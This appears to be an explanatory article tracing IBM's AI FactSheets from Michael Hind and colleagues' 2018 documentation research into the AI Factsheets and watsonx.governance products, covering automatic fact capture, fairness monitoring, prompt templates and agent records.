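# How IBM turned Michael Hind's AI FactSheets research into governance software

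## The FactSheets research before the product, 2018 to 2020

An AI FactSheet is a structured record of how an AI model or service was developed and how its makers intended people to use it. It includes the model's purpose, the data behind it, its accuracy scores and the approvals it has received. A group at IBM Research proposed the idea in August 2018. By then companies were using machine learning in decisions about credit and medical care, sometimes through cloud services built and run by another firm. Providers of these services had no agreed way to tell customers how they worked or where they failed.

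Michael Hind co-wrote the proposal, whose 2019 journal version lists fourteen authors. He works at IBM Research on AI governance and transparency, and according to IBM's profile page *Michael Hind* he also works with customers to get research into IBM products faster. He led the FactSheets project, according to a later summary he wrote with David Piorkowski and John Richards, but it was a group effort. The proposal lists its authors alphabetically. Aleksandra Mojsilović, head of AI foundations at IBM Research, presented it to the public, and Richards and Piorkowski are listed first on the later papers about method.

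### The 2018 proposal

The group modeled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier gives its own written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. Telecommunications and transport companies use these declarations. In *FactSheets* (2019), the journal version of the proposal, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues stressed that the declarations are often voluntary and that the supplier runs the tests itself. A certification, as they use the term, is compulsory and depends on outside testers.

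A FactSheet would have five kinds of content. Purpose covers what the service does and who should use it. Performance covers the test data, the test method and the results, including speed. Safety includes fairness between groups of people, whether anyone can explain the outputs, and drift, the change in live data that can make a trained model unreliable. Security covers attacks and abuse. Provenance, also called lineage, is the history of the datasets and models, in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct it.

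The first version of the proposal included completed FactSheets for two invented services. The one for a fingerprint checker gives a good idea of what the authors hoped for, and it is unusually frank for a sales document. The supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7% (the point at which false matches and false rejections are equally common), warns that children and people with a history of manual labour will get poorer results, and admits that anyone harmed has no means of redress. But the supplier answers the question about how it monitors drift with "Proprietary". Suppliers may give that answer or "not applicable".

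Others were already working on documents for datasets, but Arnold and colleagues gave three reasons to document a whole AI service. First, developers who buy AI usually call a service through a programming interface and never touch the models inside. A speech translation service, for instance, may chain together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. Second, the data scientists who build these services and the ordinary software developers who use them differ in expertise. Third, a system made of safe components may be unsafe, and it may be possible to build a safe system out of unsafe ones, so somebody has to test the whole system.

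Arnold and colleagues chose to start with voluntary, self-reported documents after surveying other industries. American makers of children's products must have them tested by an accepted laboratory, and independent agencies rate corporate bonds. The researchers concluded that compulsory outside checks suit mature industries, where people are confident that the requirements track safety. Such checks could stifle a young industry, so they relied on the market instead. Mojsilović, whose launch post VentureBeat reported in August 2018, compared the documents to nutrition labels and thought they might give suppliers a competitive advantage, as an Energy Star rating does for appliances.

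Arnold and colleagues also argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they may pick ones that make the service look good. They wanted codified tests but acknowledged that the field had no standard ones, even within a single application area. A voluntary FactSheet therefore still left the choice to the supplier.

Two related proposals, datasheets and model cards, date from the same year. A datasheet, as proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), two months after the first FactSheets paper. A model card is a short document on one trained model's intended use and measured performance, including results for different groups of people. A FactSheet covers more than either, and suppliers answering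 its proposed questions would attach a datasheet for each dataset that has one. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), an outside account, also describes a FactSheet as covering a whole AI system, and as something developers could receive together with the programming interface.

*EvalCards* (2025), which is about reporting evaluations of general-purpose models, treats it as a limitation that a FactSheet describes a service, which may combine several models. People behind the different formats later worked together. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites CLeAR, a later documentation framework that Hind wrote with Mitchell and with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who co-wrote the datasheets paper.

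### What developers could and could not write down

A year after the proposal, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* that they knew of no developers who had adopted such documents for regular use, and of no published work on the difficulties developers would face. So they interviewed some data scientists and then asked developers to write FactSheets.

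The six data scientists interviewed had spent between four months and twenty years in their current roles, and half worked in IBM's own research and development organisation. One had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to understand how it had been built. Another had to explain model performance to a business manager with no background in statistics. A third interviewee wanted a summary of key facts inside the notebook containing the model's code. Most of these uses are internal to a team or company, whereas the 2018 idea was for a supplier to inform its customers.

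For the writing exercise, nine developers of models or services inside IBM received a sample FactSheet of 39 questions and answers. Each then wrote one for their own model, as if for a marketplace where users search for and compare models. Six of the nine returned for a second session, in which they answered only ten questions and had a researcher with them for an hour. The researcher then went through the answers with them and asked why they had included what they did. The developers appreciated the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming, so length can only have been part of the problem.

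Part of the problem was that people forgot what they had done. In one case, the researchers needed to know how a data scientist had transformed a training dataset of 25 columns and 1,000 rows into one with 12 columns. The dataset was tiny by machine learning standards, and the data scientist was still available to ask, but recovering the steps took several hours over two days, until someone found the Python notebook used to perform them.

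Developers also struggled to picture their readers. They knew their own models so well that they left out information a newcomer would need, and they could not tell whether a tester or a regulator would read the documentation. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions. In human resources, a known set of stakeholders reviewed salary and retention models every year. In financial services, teams separate from the original developers often wrote around a hundred pages for known regulators with known criteria.

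The answers about bias were the most worrying. Most developers assumed that bias would not be a problem for their model, even where further questions from the researchers showed that it might be. They were unfamiliar with the ways bias can enter, so they answered "not applicable". A reader could mistake that for the result of a check, whereas a blank would at least have shown that nobody had looked. Hind and colleagues suspected that knowing the metrics would not always help. A developer might truthfully report that the training data contains no protected variable, such as race or sex, and never look for other variables that correlate with one.

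All nine developers, and all but the most senior interviewee, thought FactSheets valuable. I would not make much of this in either direction, as the saying goes, were it not that

 most of them worked for the company that had proposed the idea. That makes their praise weak evidence and their complaints rather better evidence.

### Automatic facts and human facts

Hind and colleagues found that much of the appeal of FactSheets came from a belief that software could capture most of what matters about a model. Software can capture some of these facts automatically. Many platforms can compute the usual accuracy measures, and a training run or data transformation can generate a record as it runs. IBM planned to sell this automatic capture when Dobrin (2020) announced the commercial version in December 2020.

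Other facts have to come from people, because no tool can work out what a business wants a model for or when it should not be used. Hind and colleagues took their extreme examples from a checklist then on trial in the European Union, with questions about whether a system could interfere with its users' decisions in unintended ways and whether its makers have guarded against over-reliance on it. Developers also found simpler questions hard, such as where the limits of sensible use lie or how much detail to give about a model's structure, and the quality of their answers varied a good deal.

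The two kinds of fact need different remedies. Automatic capture would have solved the case of the 25-column dataset, but it would not have helped the developers who marked bias as not applicable. For them, the researchers suggested hints and examples of good answers, and possibly a wizard, a series of questions that leads the user to a suitable answer.

### The design advice of 2019

Hind and colleagues also sketched the software an organisation would need. They started by observing that facts arise constantly and in many places. A business owner sets a performance target, a data steward records a licence, and a data scientist measures bias, each with different tools. Most of these facts go unnoticed, and the few that people record end up in unconnected systems.

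The researchers preferred an open programming interface through which any tool, from any maker, could register a model, post facts about it and retrieve them later. They imagined a publish-and-subscribe system behind the interface, in which a tool publishes a fact once and every program subscribed to such facts receives it. They accepted that a single integrated system could include every tool and a common mechanism for collecting facts, but doubted that this was wise because it would probably impose "unacceptable constraints on the tools that organizations want to use" and on how they work.

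The facts would go into a shared FactSheet repository. An organisation could register policies there to control which facts its teams collect during development. It could also register FactSheet templates, which set what a given reader sees and how it is laid out. For example, a test team may not need the business targets, and a regulator may need proof that certain tests took place but not details of the model's internal structure. Tags on individual facts would let the system hide proprietary ones from readers without the right permissions.

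None of this establishes whether the facts are true. At the end of their paper, Hind and colleagues asked whether a company's own report is enough or whether standards bodies or outside certifiers should check it, but they did not answer the question.

### The seven-step method of 2020

In June 2020 the group turned from software to procedure with *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski, Hind and colleagues, 2020). The paper drew on nearly two dozen FactSheets that the group had made for models and services in areas including language translation, weather forecasting and crop yields.

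Their method follows the AI lifecycle, the stages a model goes through from request to monitoring. A business owner asks for a model and states its purpose and constraints. A data scientist builds candidates. A model validator, who is independent of the developers, tests the chosen one, perhaps on different data, and approves or rejects it. An AI operations engineer deploys the approved model and monitors its performance. Work often returns to an earlier stage, such as when the engineer sends a failing model back to the data scientist. Each person knows things the others do not, so Richards and colleagues wanted each to record facts as the work happened.

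A small "FactSheets team" inside the organisation runs the procedure:

1. Interview the people who will read the FactSheet about the decisions they make and how much they already know.
2. Interview the people who will supply the facts, especially about what they did that nobody else knows.
3. Write a template, which is in effect a list of questions, and decide whether a tool or a person will answer each one.
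4. Fill in the template within the team, as a rough trial.
5. Have the real producers fill it in, each for their own part of the lifecycle.
6. Have real readers go through the result item by item, imagining that they are doing their jobs with it, and report what is missing, superfluous or confusing.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and other formats.

The method begins with the readers because developers in the 2019 study could not guess what readers needed. Richards and colleagues suggested starting simply, with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role.

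Their main conclusion was that "one size does not fit all", which they illustrated with a single object-detection model from IBM's open-source catalogue, the Model Asset eXchange. A developer browsing the catalogue gets a ten-question template, close to the short form of 2019, about purpose, training data, inputs and performance. If the developer builds the model into a service that sorts phone photographs of damaged property and sends out repair crews, the city ethics board that has to approve the service needs to know about personal data and European privacy law. It might also ask whether crowded streets make damage harder to detect, so that richer and quieter neighbourhoods get more repairs. The board's template asks for every possible issue of bias even where the training data contains no protected attributes, so developers can't use that absence to avoid the question, as they had a year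 earlier.

FactSheets also vary widely in length. One in a regulated industry may be more than a hundred pages long, while a start-up selling a text-analysis component may need to state little more than the component's purpose, inputs and outputs.

If every organisation designs its own FactSheet templates, an outside buyer cannot easily compare FactSheets from different organisations. Nutrition labels are useful because every packet uses the same format, and many participants in the 2019 study had wanted to compare two FactSheets side by side. Richards and colleagues expected common standards to emerge eventually, but for the foreseeable future they prioritised usefulness within one organisation over comparison between several.

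IBM published the method on a website, AI FactSheets 360, in mid-2020. The site also offered research papers, example FactSheets and an approach to governing the AI lifecycle. One example describes a model that sorts audio clips into five classes. The first version of this FactSheet came from interviews with the data scientists who had built the model, according to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023). In IBM's *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, which announced the site, Mojsilović and her colleague Francesca Rossi wrote that a FactSheet need not explain every technical detail or disclose proprietary information.

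There was still little evidence that the method worked. In *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, a 2021 revision, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues reported strong positive feedback from early trials in three IBM teams. Data scientists said having a specific reader in mind helped them decide what to write. Richards and colleagues also recommended involving the people a model affects, such as patients or loan applicants, but reported no trial of this. When they introduced their later healthcare case study, Piorkowski and Richards (2022) still described the method as promising but not yet evaluated with real AI systems.

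In the trials, one complete FactSheet took up to 24 working hours, about half of which was spent collecting readers' comments and revising the text. Richards and colleagues thought better software could reduce the total, but they expected that people in different roles would still meet.

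## The first commercial version, 2020 to 2022

On 9 December 2020, six months after the FactSheets group published its method, IBM announced that it would sell software to do part of the work. It planned to add AI Factsheets in 2021 to Watson Studio, its tool for building models. Watson Studio is part of Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data and AI platform.

Seth Dobrin, IBM's chief AI officer, promised that the software would have three parts. A template would define which facts to collect about a model, including which regulations apply and who may use it. Automated capture would gather those facts throughout the AI lifecycle. Automated reporting would turn them into a FactSheet, in several formats for readers inside and outside the company. Dobrin gave the example of an imaginary telecommunications company that documents its models for regulators by hand and unevenly. With the software, the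 company could specify what it wanted to know about each model and get the documents automatically.

In the same example, the company took advice from IBM Services for AI at Scale, a consulting business that IBM launched that day to assess clients' AI ethics and help them draw up principles. The research group's method had depended on interviews with the people who read and write FactSheets. None of the three software parts covered those interviews, so a customer who wanted them would have to do them in-house or pay consultants.

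In its press release, IBM (2020) kept the researchers' comparison with nutrition labels and predicted that "standardizing and publicizing" such information would build trust across the industry. The planned software would not standardize or publicize the information by itself, because each customer would choose its own template and decide whether to show the result to outsiders. IBM also included the usual warning that it could change or withdraw its plans without notice.

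Dobrin cited a survey that IBM had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult to show that customers needed the product. In the survey, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time documenting data and models for compliance and reporting, compared with 56% at smaller companies and 62% overall. IBM's summary of the survey, *Scaling AI, Not Risks*, defines larger companies as those with more than 500 employees. Morning Consult collected the 750 responses over three days in October 2020 from IT decision makers in the United States who worked with AI.

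This is decent evidence that documentation took up people's time, but weaker evidence for the product, because nobody reported hours and a medium amount of time may be appropriate for the job. Dobrin also mentioned that 84% of respondents thought consumers were more likely to choose a company that is open about how it builds AI, but the respondents were AI professionals guessing about consumers. Dobrin left out a figure more relevant to the design, which is that 47% considered governance tools that don't work across all data environments a large or medium barrier to trustworthy AI.

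### The design in the patent

IBM had applied for a patent on software of this kind on 1 November 2019, thirteen months before the announcement. The US patent office granted it on 1 March 2022, as number 11,263,188. Hind is one of the fifteen inventors, along with Mojsilović, Richards, Piorkowski and others from the FactSheets papers. The inventors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what.

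Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation*, start from a complaint familiar from the 2019 interviews, that documenting an AI system can take days, weeks or even months. A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what it protects, and the first one here covers a computer that takes these steps:

1. Load an AI model into memory.
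2. Read a "model facts policy", which lists the data to collect about models.
3. Read the facts about this model that the policy calls for.
4. Read a FactSheet template, which selects some of those facts and puts them in order.
5. Store the selected facts in the model's FactSheet.

In 2019, Hind and colleagues sketched a separation of policy from template that lets a company add a new kind of reader without collecting any facts again. Dobrin's announcement merged the two, so that the template determined which facts to collect.

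The first claim doesn't specify how the facts get into the computer's storage, so a person could type them all in. Narrower claims cover automatic collection, in which tasks in the machine learning workflow generate the facts as people build, test, deploy and monitor the model. Another narrower claim covers combining several models' FactSheets into one for a whole application, which preserves part of the 2018 argument for documenting services. Another covers a FactSheet that grows continually, keeping all earlier information and adding a new version whenever the model changes.

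The patent is the closest thing to a design plan linking the research to the product. Its inventors came from the research group, and the parts it describes closely match the three that Dobrin promised. But it doesn't prove that IBM's engineers built the product to this design, since companies patent many things they never ship.

### What IBM released in January 2022

IBM's description of the product changed during 2021. In March, Datanami's *A Nutrition Label for AI*, a news article based on an interview with Dobrin, described it as an addition to Watson OpenScale, IBM's service for monitoring models for quality, fairness and drift. The product would produce a PDF that a regulator or an experienced data analyst could read, though Dobrin thought it a little too difficult for the ordinary business user. He also expected the product to go well beyond documentation by identifying which inputs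 were causing a model's bias and recommending corrections. In April, IBM (2021) again promised a version in Watson Studio by the end of the year.

IBM eventually made AI Factsheets part of Watson Knowledge Catalog instead, where a company keeps track of its data and models. Sabhlok (2022) announced the release on IBM's community site on 23 January 2022, in *Introducing AI Factsheets on Cloud Pak for Data as a Service*. The software ran on the version of Cloud Pak for Data that IBM hosts in the cloud. IBM had nearly kept to its timetable. The release history in piwheels' *ibm-aigov-facts-client* (2021) dates version 1.0.0 of the Python library that collects the facts to 15 December 2021.

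The catalogue suited the readers IBM now had in mind, because a validator who must approve a model has little reason to open the workbench where a data scientist writes code. IBM later let customers install the service with either Watson Knowledge Catalog or Watson Studio, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*.

The launch focused mainly on automated capture, one of Dobrin's three parts. Sabhlok described how the software collects training scores and deployment details, and how validators and approvers get an up-to-date view of them. He didn't mention templates or different formats for different readers, though these may have existed, since a short launch post can omit features. Still, capture was clearly what IBM expected to sell. Sabhlok wrote about validation within the company, audits and outside regulation, but no longer about publishing anything for an industry or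 its customers.

Sabhlok also argued that automation would free data scientists from writing lengthy documents, but gave no figure for the time saved. The only available comparison is rough. The OECD reports that IBM's handmade FactSheet for the audio classifier took about a week, while the training notebook in IBM's later product tutorial runs in one to three minutes. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the week included interviews and several rounds of revision with experts and possible users, which a notebook cannot do.

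### How automatic capture works

The Python library ibm-aigov-facts-client begins capturing facts about a model in the notebook where a data scientist writes and runs the code that trains it. IBM designed the library to work on IBM Cloud, on other companies' machine learning services or in a notebook connected to neither. A later exercise in CloudPak-Outcomes, a collection of IBM training labs on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses the library to document a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

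The data scientist starts the library, names the experiment, and then runs ordinary training code. In this case the code trains a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 100. The notebook contains no code to copy the model's settings into a factsheet. The library records each training run under its own identifier, and a later command exports the facts from that run to IBM's platform.

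The library appears to use MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine learning experiments, to record facts. DepScope's *ibm-aigov-facts-client*, an automated report on the package, lists a slimmed-down edition of MLflow among the package's twelve dependencies. In MLflow's automatic mode, a single command starts logging for every supported modelling library as soon as the notebook imports it, which would explain how IBM's library can work without separate logging commands. However, DepScope examined a 2026 version, and the dependency alone does not establish which parts of MLflow IBM uses. If IBM does use the automatic mode, its own contribution is mostly in what happens to the facts after MLflow records them.

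Next the data scientist describes the model and saves it. In the lab, this takes a fair amount of handwritten code to specify the model's name and type, its software environment, the column it predicts and the source of its training data. Sabhlok lists the input schema (the names and types of the fields a model expects) among the facts the library captures, but the lab notebook also contains a handwritten list of all 22 fields in the training data.

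The code that loads the data is separate from the code that describes where the data came from, and nothing in the notebook ensures that they agree. A reader of the factsheet may assume that software traced the data source, when a person declared it. The library also lets the data scientist add any other fact as a tag. The lab exports a tag containing a link back to the notebook, with "tbd" in place of the notebook's identifier.

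Saving the model places it in Watson Machine Learning, IBM's service for storing and running models. IBM's *AI governance tutorial* follows a mortgage-approval model from this point at the fictional Golden Bank. The model already has a factsheet with its training metrics, data source and input schema, but the learner still has to register the model. To do this, the learner clicks a button to track it and attaches it to an AI use case they have already named and described. A use case is the record of a business purpose, under which the software groups models and their factsheets.

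A data scientist can also register a model from a notebook, using a few lines of code from IBM's *Registering models for tracking with AI Factsheets*. Validators look for models in the inventory of use cases, and an unregistered model's facts do not appear there, even if the library recorded them. Anyone with access can click "Untrack" to detach a model from its use case.

The data scientist then moves the model into a deployment space, a separate area for testing or running models, and creates a deployment that other programs can call. The factsheet records the deployment's name, identifier and software specification, and the use case's lifecycle view shows the model at the next stage.

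The measurements after deployment come from Watson OpenScale, which was an established product before AI Factsheets existed. The December 2020 press release described how Regions Bank had used it to monitor a model's accuracy continuously. Someone has to configure it for each model. In the second half of IBM's *AI governance tutorial*, another notebook sets up the monitors, and the learner uploads labelled data that the model did not see in training.

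OpenScale then compares the results with thresholds. Golden Bank measures quality by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The threshold is 0.7, and the model scores at least 0.9.

For fairness, the bank uses a measure known as disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome:

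fairness score = (share of women approved ÷ share of men approved) × 100%

The model passes if the score is at least 80%. OpenScale can also test copies of the applications in which it switches the applicant's gender and any related inputs but changes nothing else. This helps separate the model's treatment of gender from other differences between the men and women who applied. Golden Bank's model scores over 100%, so women do better than men on this measure. IBM presents that as comfortably exceeding the requirement, although this minimum threshold would never flag a model that treated men badly.

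Once the results are in, a person marks the validation as complete and approves the model for production. The use case shows the model as evaluated and approved, and OpenScale's results appear in the factsheet. In the tutorial, one learner, in the role of a data scientist, both builds and approves the model. This is convenient for teaching, but the research group's method had an independent validator approve the model, so a company following that method would have to assign the two jobs to different people.

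OpenScale also brought in facts about external models, those built or run outside IBM's tools. In the 2022 release, it could pass metadata about models on two competing services, Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning, to Watson Knowledge Catalog. *Adding an external model to the model inventory* explains that a data scientist could instead use the Python library to create a catalogue entry for the model, which could itself stay in, for example, Amazon's storage. Either way, somebody then had to attach the entry to a use case. This partly met the 2019 design advice, which had favoured an open interface for tools from any maker, but IBM's own catalogue and monitoring service remained central.

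### An illustrative credit-risk model

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. The bank and its figures are invented, but the division of work follows IBM's tutorials and documentation.

| Step | Facts that arrive automatically | Tool | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | None | AI use case | Name, business purpose and any limits on use |
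| Training | Settings, training scores and input schema | Python library | Experiment name and any extra tags, such as why the team dropped a variable |
| Saving | Model identifier | Watson Machine Learning | Model name and type, source of the training data |
| Registration | Link to the use case, lifecycle stage | AI Factsheets | The decision to track the model, and a version number |
| Deployment | Deployment identifier and software specification | Watson Machine Learning | Deployment name and type |
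| Evaluation | Quality, fairness and drift results | Watson OpenScale | Test data, thresholds and the groups to compare |
| Approval | Updated status | OpenScale and the AI use case | The decision itself |

Suppose the model approves 45% of women and 50% of men at its first evaluation. Its fairness score is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%, and it passes. Six months later it approves 36% of women and still 50% of men, so the score falls to 72% and the model fails. Nobody has to remember to record the change, whereas a FactSheet that developers filled in by hand before launch would still show 90%.

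However, OpenScale produces this score only if someone has set it to compare women with men. If the bank never includes older applicants in a comparison, the factsheet has no result for them. Developers who answered "not applicable" to questions about bias in 2019 could get much the same result by leaving the fairness monitor off.

The bank could also lose its first result, the 90%, when a new evaluation produced the 72%, unless somebody had exported a report before then. IBM warns in its documentation for a later version of the product that a factsheet holds only the most recent activity in each category, and that a new evaluation overwrites the last. The design that Arnold and colleagues patented would have kept both results, and an auditor would need the first to establish what the bank knew when it approved the model.

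## AI Factsheets inside watsonx.governance, 2023 to 2026

Besides the hosted service Sabhlok announced, IBM sells Cloud Pak for Data in numbered versions that customers install themselves. In version 4.5, AI Factsheets was an optional part of Watson Knowledge Catalog. IBM made it a separate service in version 4.6, at no extra charge to customers who already had the platform. That version came out in November 2022, according to IBM's *What's new and changed in Db2*, the release notes for one of the platform's databases.

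Version 4.6 also let customers change the templates for reports on models and use cases. The researchers had wanted a different template for each kind of reader, but IBM described the feature only as a way to meet "the needs of your organization".

IBM then made the service easier to use with software customers already had. From December 2022, customers could connect it to their existing copy of OpenPages, IBM's product for managing risk and regulatory compliance. From March 2023, they could save external models to any catalogue they had access to, rather than only the platform's central one.

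### The move into watsonx.governance

IBM (2023) announced watsonx.governance on 14 November 2023 and again offered customers a "nutrition label" for AI, the comparison Mojsilović had made in 2018. The product went on sale on 5 December, as ITPro's *IBM's watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* reported. It was the third part of watsonx, IBM's newer platform for AI and data. IBM's *From the Newsroom* (2023), a bulletin of the same date, presented it as a single platform for governing both generative AI and older predictive models.

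At first, customers who installed the software themselves had to combine separate services. *Introducing Cloud Pak for Data v4.8* (Prasad and Singh, 2023) announced that version on 29 November. Its full governance package for machine learning consisted of five services: AI Factsheets, Watson OpenScale, OpenPages, Watson Studio and the renamed IBM Knowledge Catalog. Starting with update 4.8.3, watsonx.governance installed AI Factsheets, OpenScale and OpenPages together and added support for generative AI. Customers could still install AI Factsheets separately, but then it covered only machine learning models, so they needed watsonx.governance to create factsheets for language model prompts.

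IBM ended support for stand-alone use of AI Factsheets with version 5.3.0 of the underlying platform, which it had by then renamed IBM Software Hub. *What's New in IBM Software Hub v5.3* (Karishma, 2025) introduced that version in December 2025. In a notice on its documentation page *AI Factsheets*, IBM requires all customers to use the service within watsonx.governance and tells those with stand-alone installations to finish migrating before a coming release permanently removes the stand-alone option.

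IBM's documentation of this change is confusing. The main release notes for 5.3 leave it out of their list of removals. The page with the notice now covers version 5.4, which IBM (2026) introduced in June 2026, but the text below the notice still describes the stand-alone service as an option. That text is presumably left over from earlier releases, since the notice is explicit and names a version. IBM still lists AI Factsheets under the ordinary Cloud Pak for Data licences and doesn't explain whether customers with only those licences will have to pay more.

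In 2019 Hind and colleagues doubted that a single integrated system was wise, because it would limit the tools a company could use. IBM's bundle is less restrictive than the system they had in mind, since data scientists can build models elsewhere and register them. But a company that uses other firms' software for monitoring and risk management, and wants only the factsheets from IBM, now has to get them through watsonx.governance.

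### How the record is arranged

A company keeps its AI use cases in an inventory and attaches models and prompts to each one. Catalogues used to hold these records, and in October 2025 IBM released a command-line tool for moving them into inventories. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* explains that a single use case can hold several versions of a model, or several approaches to the same problem. The bank in the credit-risk example could attach both its random forest and a simpler model that is easier to explain to applicants, and compare them there.

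The software starts to fill in a factsheet when somebody turns on tracking. From then on, actions such as saving, evaluating or deploying the model add facts to it, and the use case shows how far the model has got:

- **Develop:** someone has saved the model in a project, the workspace where a team builds it.
- **Validate:** someone has evaluated the model, in either a project or a deployment space.
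- **Operate:** the model has a deployment in production.

IBM used to have a Test phase and now lists the facts from that phase under Validate, because it wanted the phases to follow the model's progress rather than the place where an evaluation happened. A data scientist can evaluate a model in the project where they built it, and the model will appear under Validate even if no independent validator has looked at it. But prompts can go through separate projects for development and validation, which makes it easy for a company to divide the work between different people.

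IBM's typical workflow has much the same roles as the research group's 2020 method, but adds a risk officer, who may review and approve the model before deployment, and an application developer, who can monitor it in production. IBM accepts that a company might combine some of these roles, but doesn't warn against combining developer and validator.

The risk officer may work mostly in OpenPages, which appears in watsonx.governance as the Governance console. If the company connects AI Factsheets to the console, the software copies facts from the factsheets into it. The console also collects facts that software can't capture, through questionnaires that score the risk of a planned system. By December 2024, IBM (2024) also offered assessments of whether regulations such as the EU AI Act apply.

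These questionnaires could catch some unexamined "not applicable" answers like those developers gave in 2019. According to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025), a reviewer can flag an answer in the console and send it back, and since April 2025 can flag the same question again after accepting a new answer. This review is probably more useful against careless answers than automatic capture, but it depends on the company appointing a reviewer who knows enough to object.

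The factsheet's main readers are still the validators and approvers inside the company. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* notes that users can also download the factsheet and send it to other stakeholders or to auditors. Each company decides whether to do so.

### Prompts and other companies' models

A company that uses a large language model usually did not train it. Its own work goes into the prompt, so IBM made factsheets able to document prompt templates. A prompt template is a reusable set of instructions with blanks, called variables, for the details of each request. An insurer might write one that asks for a three-sentence summary of a claim, with a variable for the claim's text.

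IBM lists different facts for a prompt template and for a conventional model:

| | Machine learning model | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training project and source of the training data | Name and provider of the foundation model |
| Design | Model type, software specification and input schema | Description, input, variables, and settings such as how the model picks each next word |
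| Evaluation | Quality, fairness, drift and explanations of the model's overall behaviour | Results of the latest evaluation |
| Further details | Deployment details, number and size of requests, response times | Attached files and supporting documents |

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people build on. It may come from IBM or from another company, and IBM mentions models from OpenAI and models on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. The insurer can record which model it chose, what it asked the model to do and how good the summaries were. It can also set alerts for abusive language or personal information.

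A factsheet can't record what the provider hasn't disclosed, which often includes the training data and may include the provider's own safety tests. The standard categories have no field for either. If the provider publishes a model card, the insurer can attach it as a file, but must still trust the provider that the contents are accurate.

Arnold and colleagues had customers like this in mind in 2018, but they wanted the supplier to write the FactSheet. In watsonx.governance the customer writes it, so the provenance section lists only a name and a provider.

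For models that run outside IBM's platform, customers use a "detached" prompt template, a record of the prompt that IBM's software can evaluate while the model stays with the other provider. Users had to create these records with code in a notebook until May 2025, when IBM added a way to do it through the ordinary interface. In version 5.4, IBM removed the requirement to have watsonx.ai, its tool for building with foundation models, to evaluate the templates. Customers now have to take AI Factsheets as part of a larger product, but they need less of IBM's other software to document a competitor's model.

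Support for chatbots came later and with more restrictions. Since December 2025, customers have been able to govern prompt templates that take a chat as input, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2026). They can evaluate these templates only in a production space, using only the requests and responses that the software logs there. The software does not support test sets with known good answers for these templates, so it can't calculate measures that compare a response with a reference text.

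This is awkward for a validator, who is supposed to test a system before approving it for production. The factsheet will contain no evaluation until the chatbot is in use, unless the company sets up a production space that customers can't reach or tests the chatbot with other software and attaches the results.

### The link with Amazon SageMaker

On 11 December 2024, IBM announced a closer link with Amazon SageMaker than in the 2022 release, connecting it to the Governance console. Companies would be able to assess a SageMaker model's risk and approve it through a customisable workflow. They could also share data from SageMaker's Model Registry, which tracks model versions, and from SageMaker Model Cards, Amazon's documents about models. These cards share their name with the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

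Exchanging model cards could save a team from retyping a model's purpose and test results in IBM's system after entering them in Amazon's. It also connects two kinds of documentation that began as separate research proposals, although the connection is between two companies' products and is not a common standard.

IBM wrote in one paragraph of its announcement that it planned to deliver the integration that month, and a little further on that the integration was already available through Amazon's software marketplace. The integration had certainly shipped by June 2025, when IBM changed which use cases it covered. Until then, the software synchronised only use cases that belonged directly to the business unit the customer had chosen for the connection. After the change, it also synchronised those of smaller units within that one. If a bank had connected its lending division, for example, the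 software would now include the use cases of the mortgage team inside it.

In these notes, IBM confirms that use cases pass between the two systems but does not mention model cards, so the notes are weaker evidence that cards are exchanged as announced. The link also runs through the risk-management console, so a customer could have a SageMaker model's approval and risk score in IBM's software without the kind of detailed factsheet that the Python library produces.

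### Records for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often using other software such as a search engine or a payment service. An agent is harder to document than a single prompt because its behaviour depends on the tools it can reach as well as on the model. The 2018 argument for documenting whole services also applies to agents, since safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

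IBM has put its records for agents mainly in the Governance console. In June 2025, Verdict, a business news site, reported that IBM planned to add risk assessments for new agents, audit trails and a catalogue of tools by 27 June. On 26 June, IBM added a type of record called AI Agent and a workflow for bringing an agent into the company. A questionnaire for identifying an agent's risks first appears in the release notes on 12 December.

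The questionnaire covers the agent and its underlying model, including the model's training, inputs and output behavior. In *Securing AI Risk*, a post on IBM's community site, Sosa (2026) recommended it as a way to find problems before deployment. The questions do not depend on what the company wants the agent for, so the company can reuse the answers for another use of the same agent. But an agent that drafts emails poses very different risks if it can also issue refunds, so a company would need to assess those risks separately for each use case. The questions about training may also be hard to answer for a model from another provider.

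Also on 12 December 2025, IBM introduced monitoring for agents built with watsonx Orchestrate, its tool for creating and running them. The software collects a trace of what each agent does in production, calculates metrics from the traces and displays the results with alerts. The FactSheets researchers wanted this kind of automatic capture, but here it starts only once the agent is in production.

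In version 5.4, in June 2026, IBM added a record type for the tools that agents use and separate libraries for tools and agents. A company can now list a payment service once and review it as a tool that several agents may share. IBM listed only fixes under AI Factsheets itself for version 5.4, as it had for 5.3. It announced the agent questionnaire and the monitoring in its notes for the hosted service. IBM does not describe, in those notes or in the notes for 5.3 and 5.4, an agent factsheet that combines people's answers and the facts software collects in one document.

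## What the product shows about industry's uptake of documentation research

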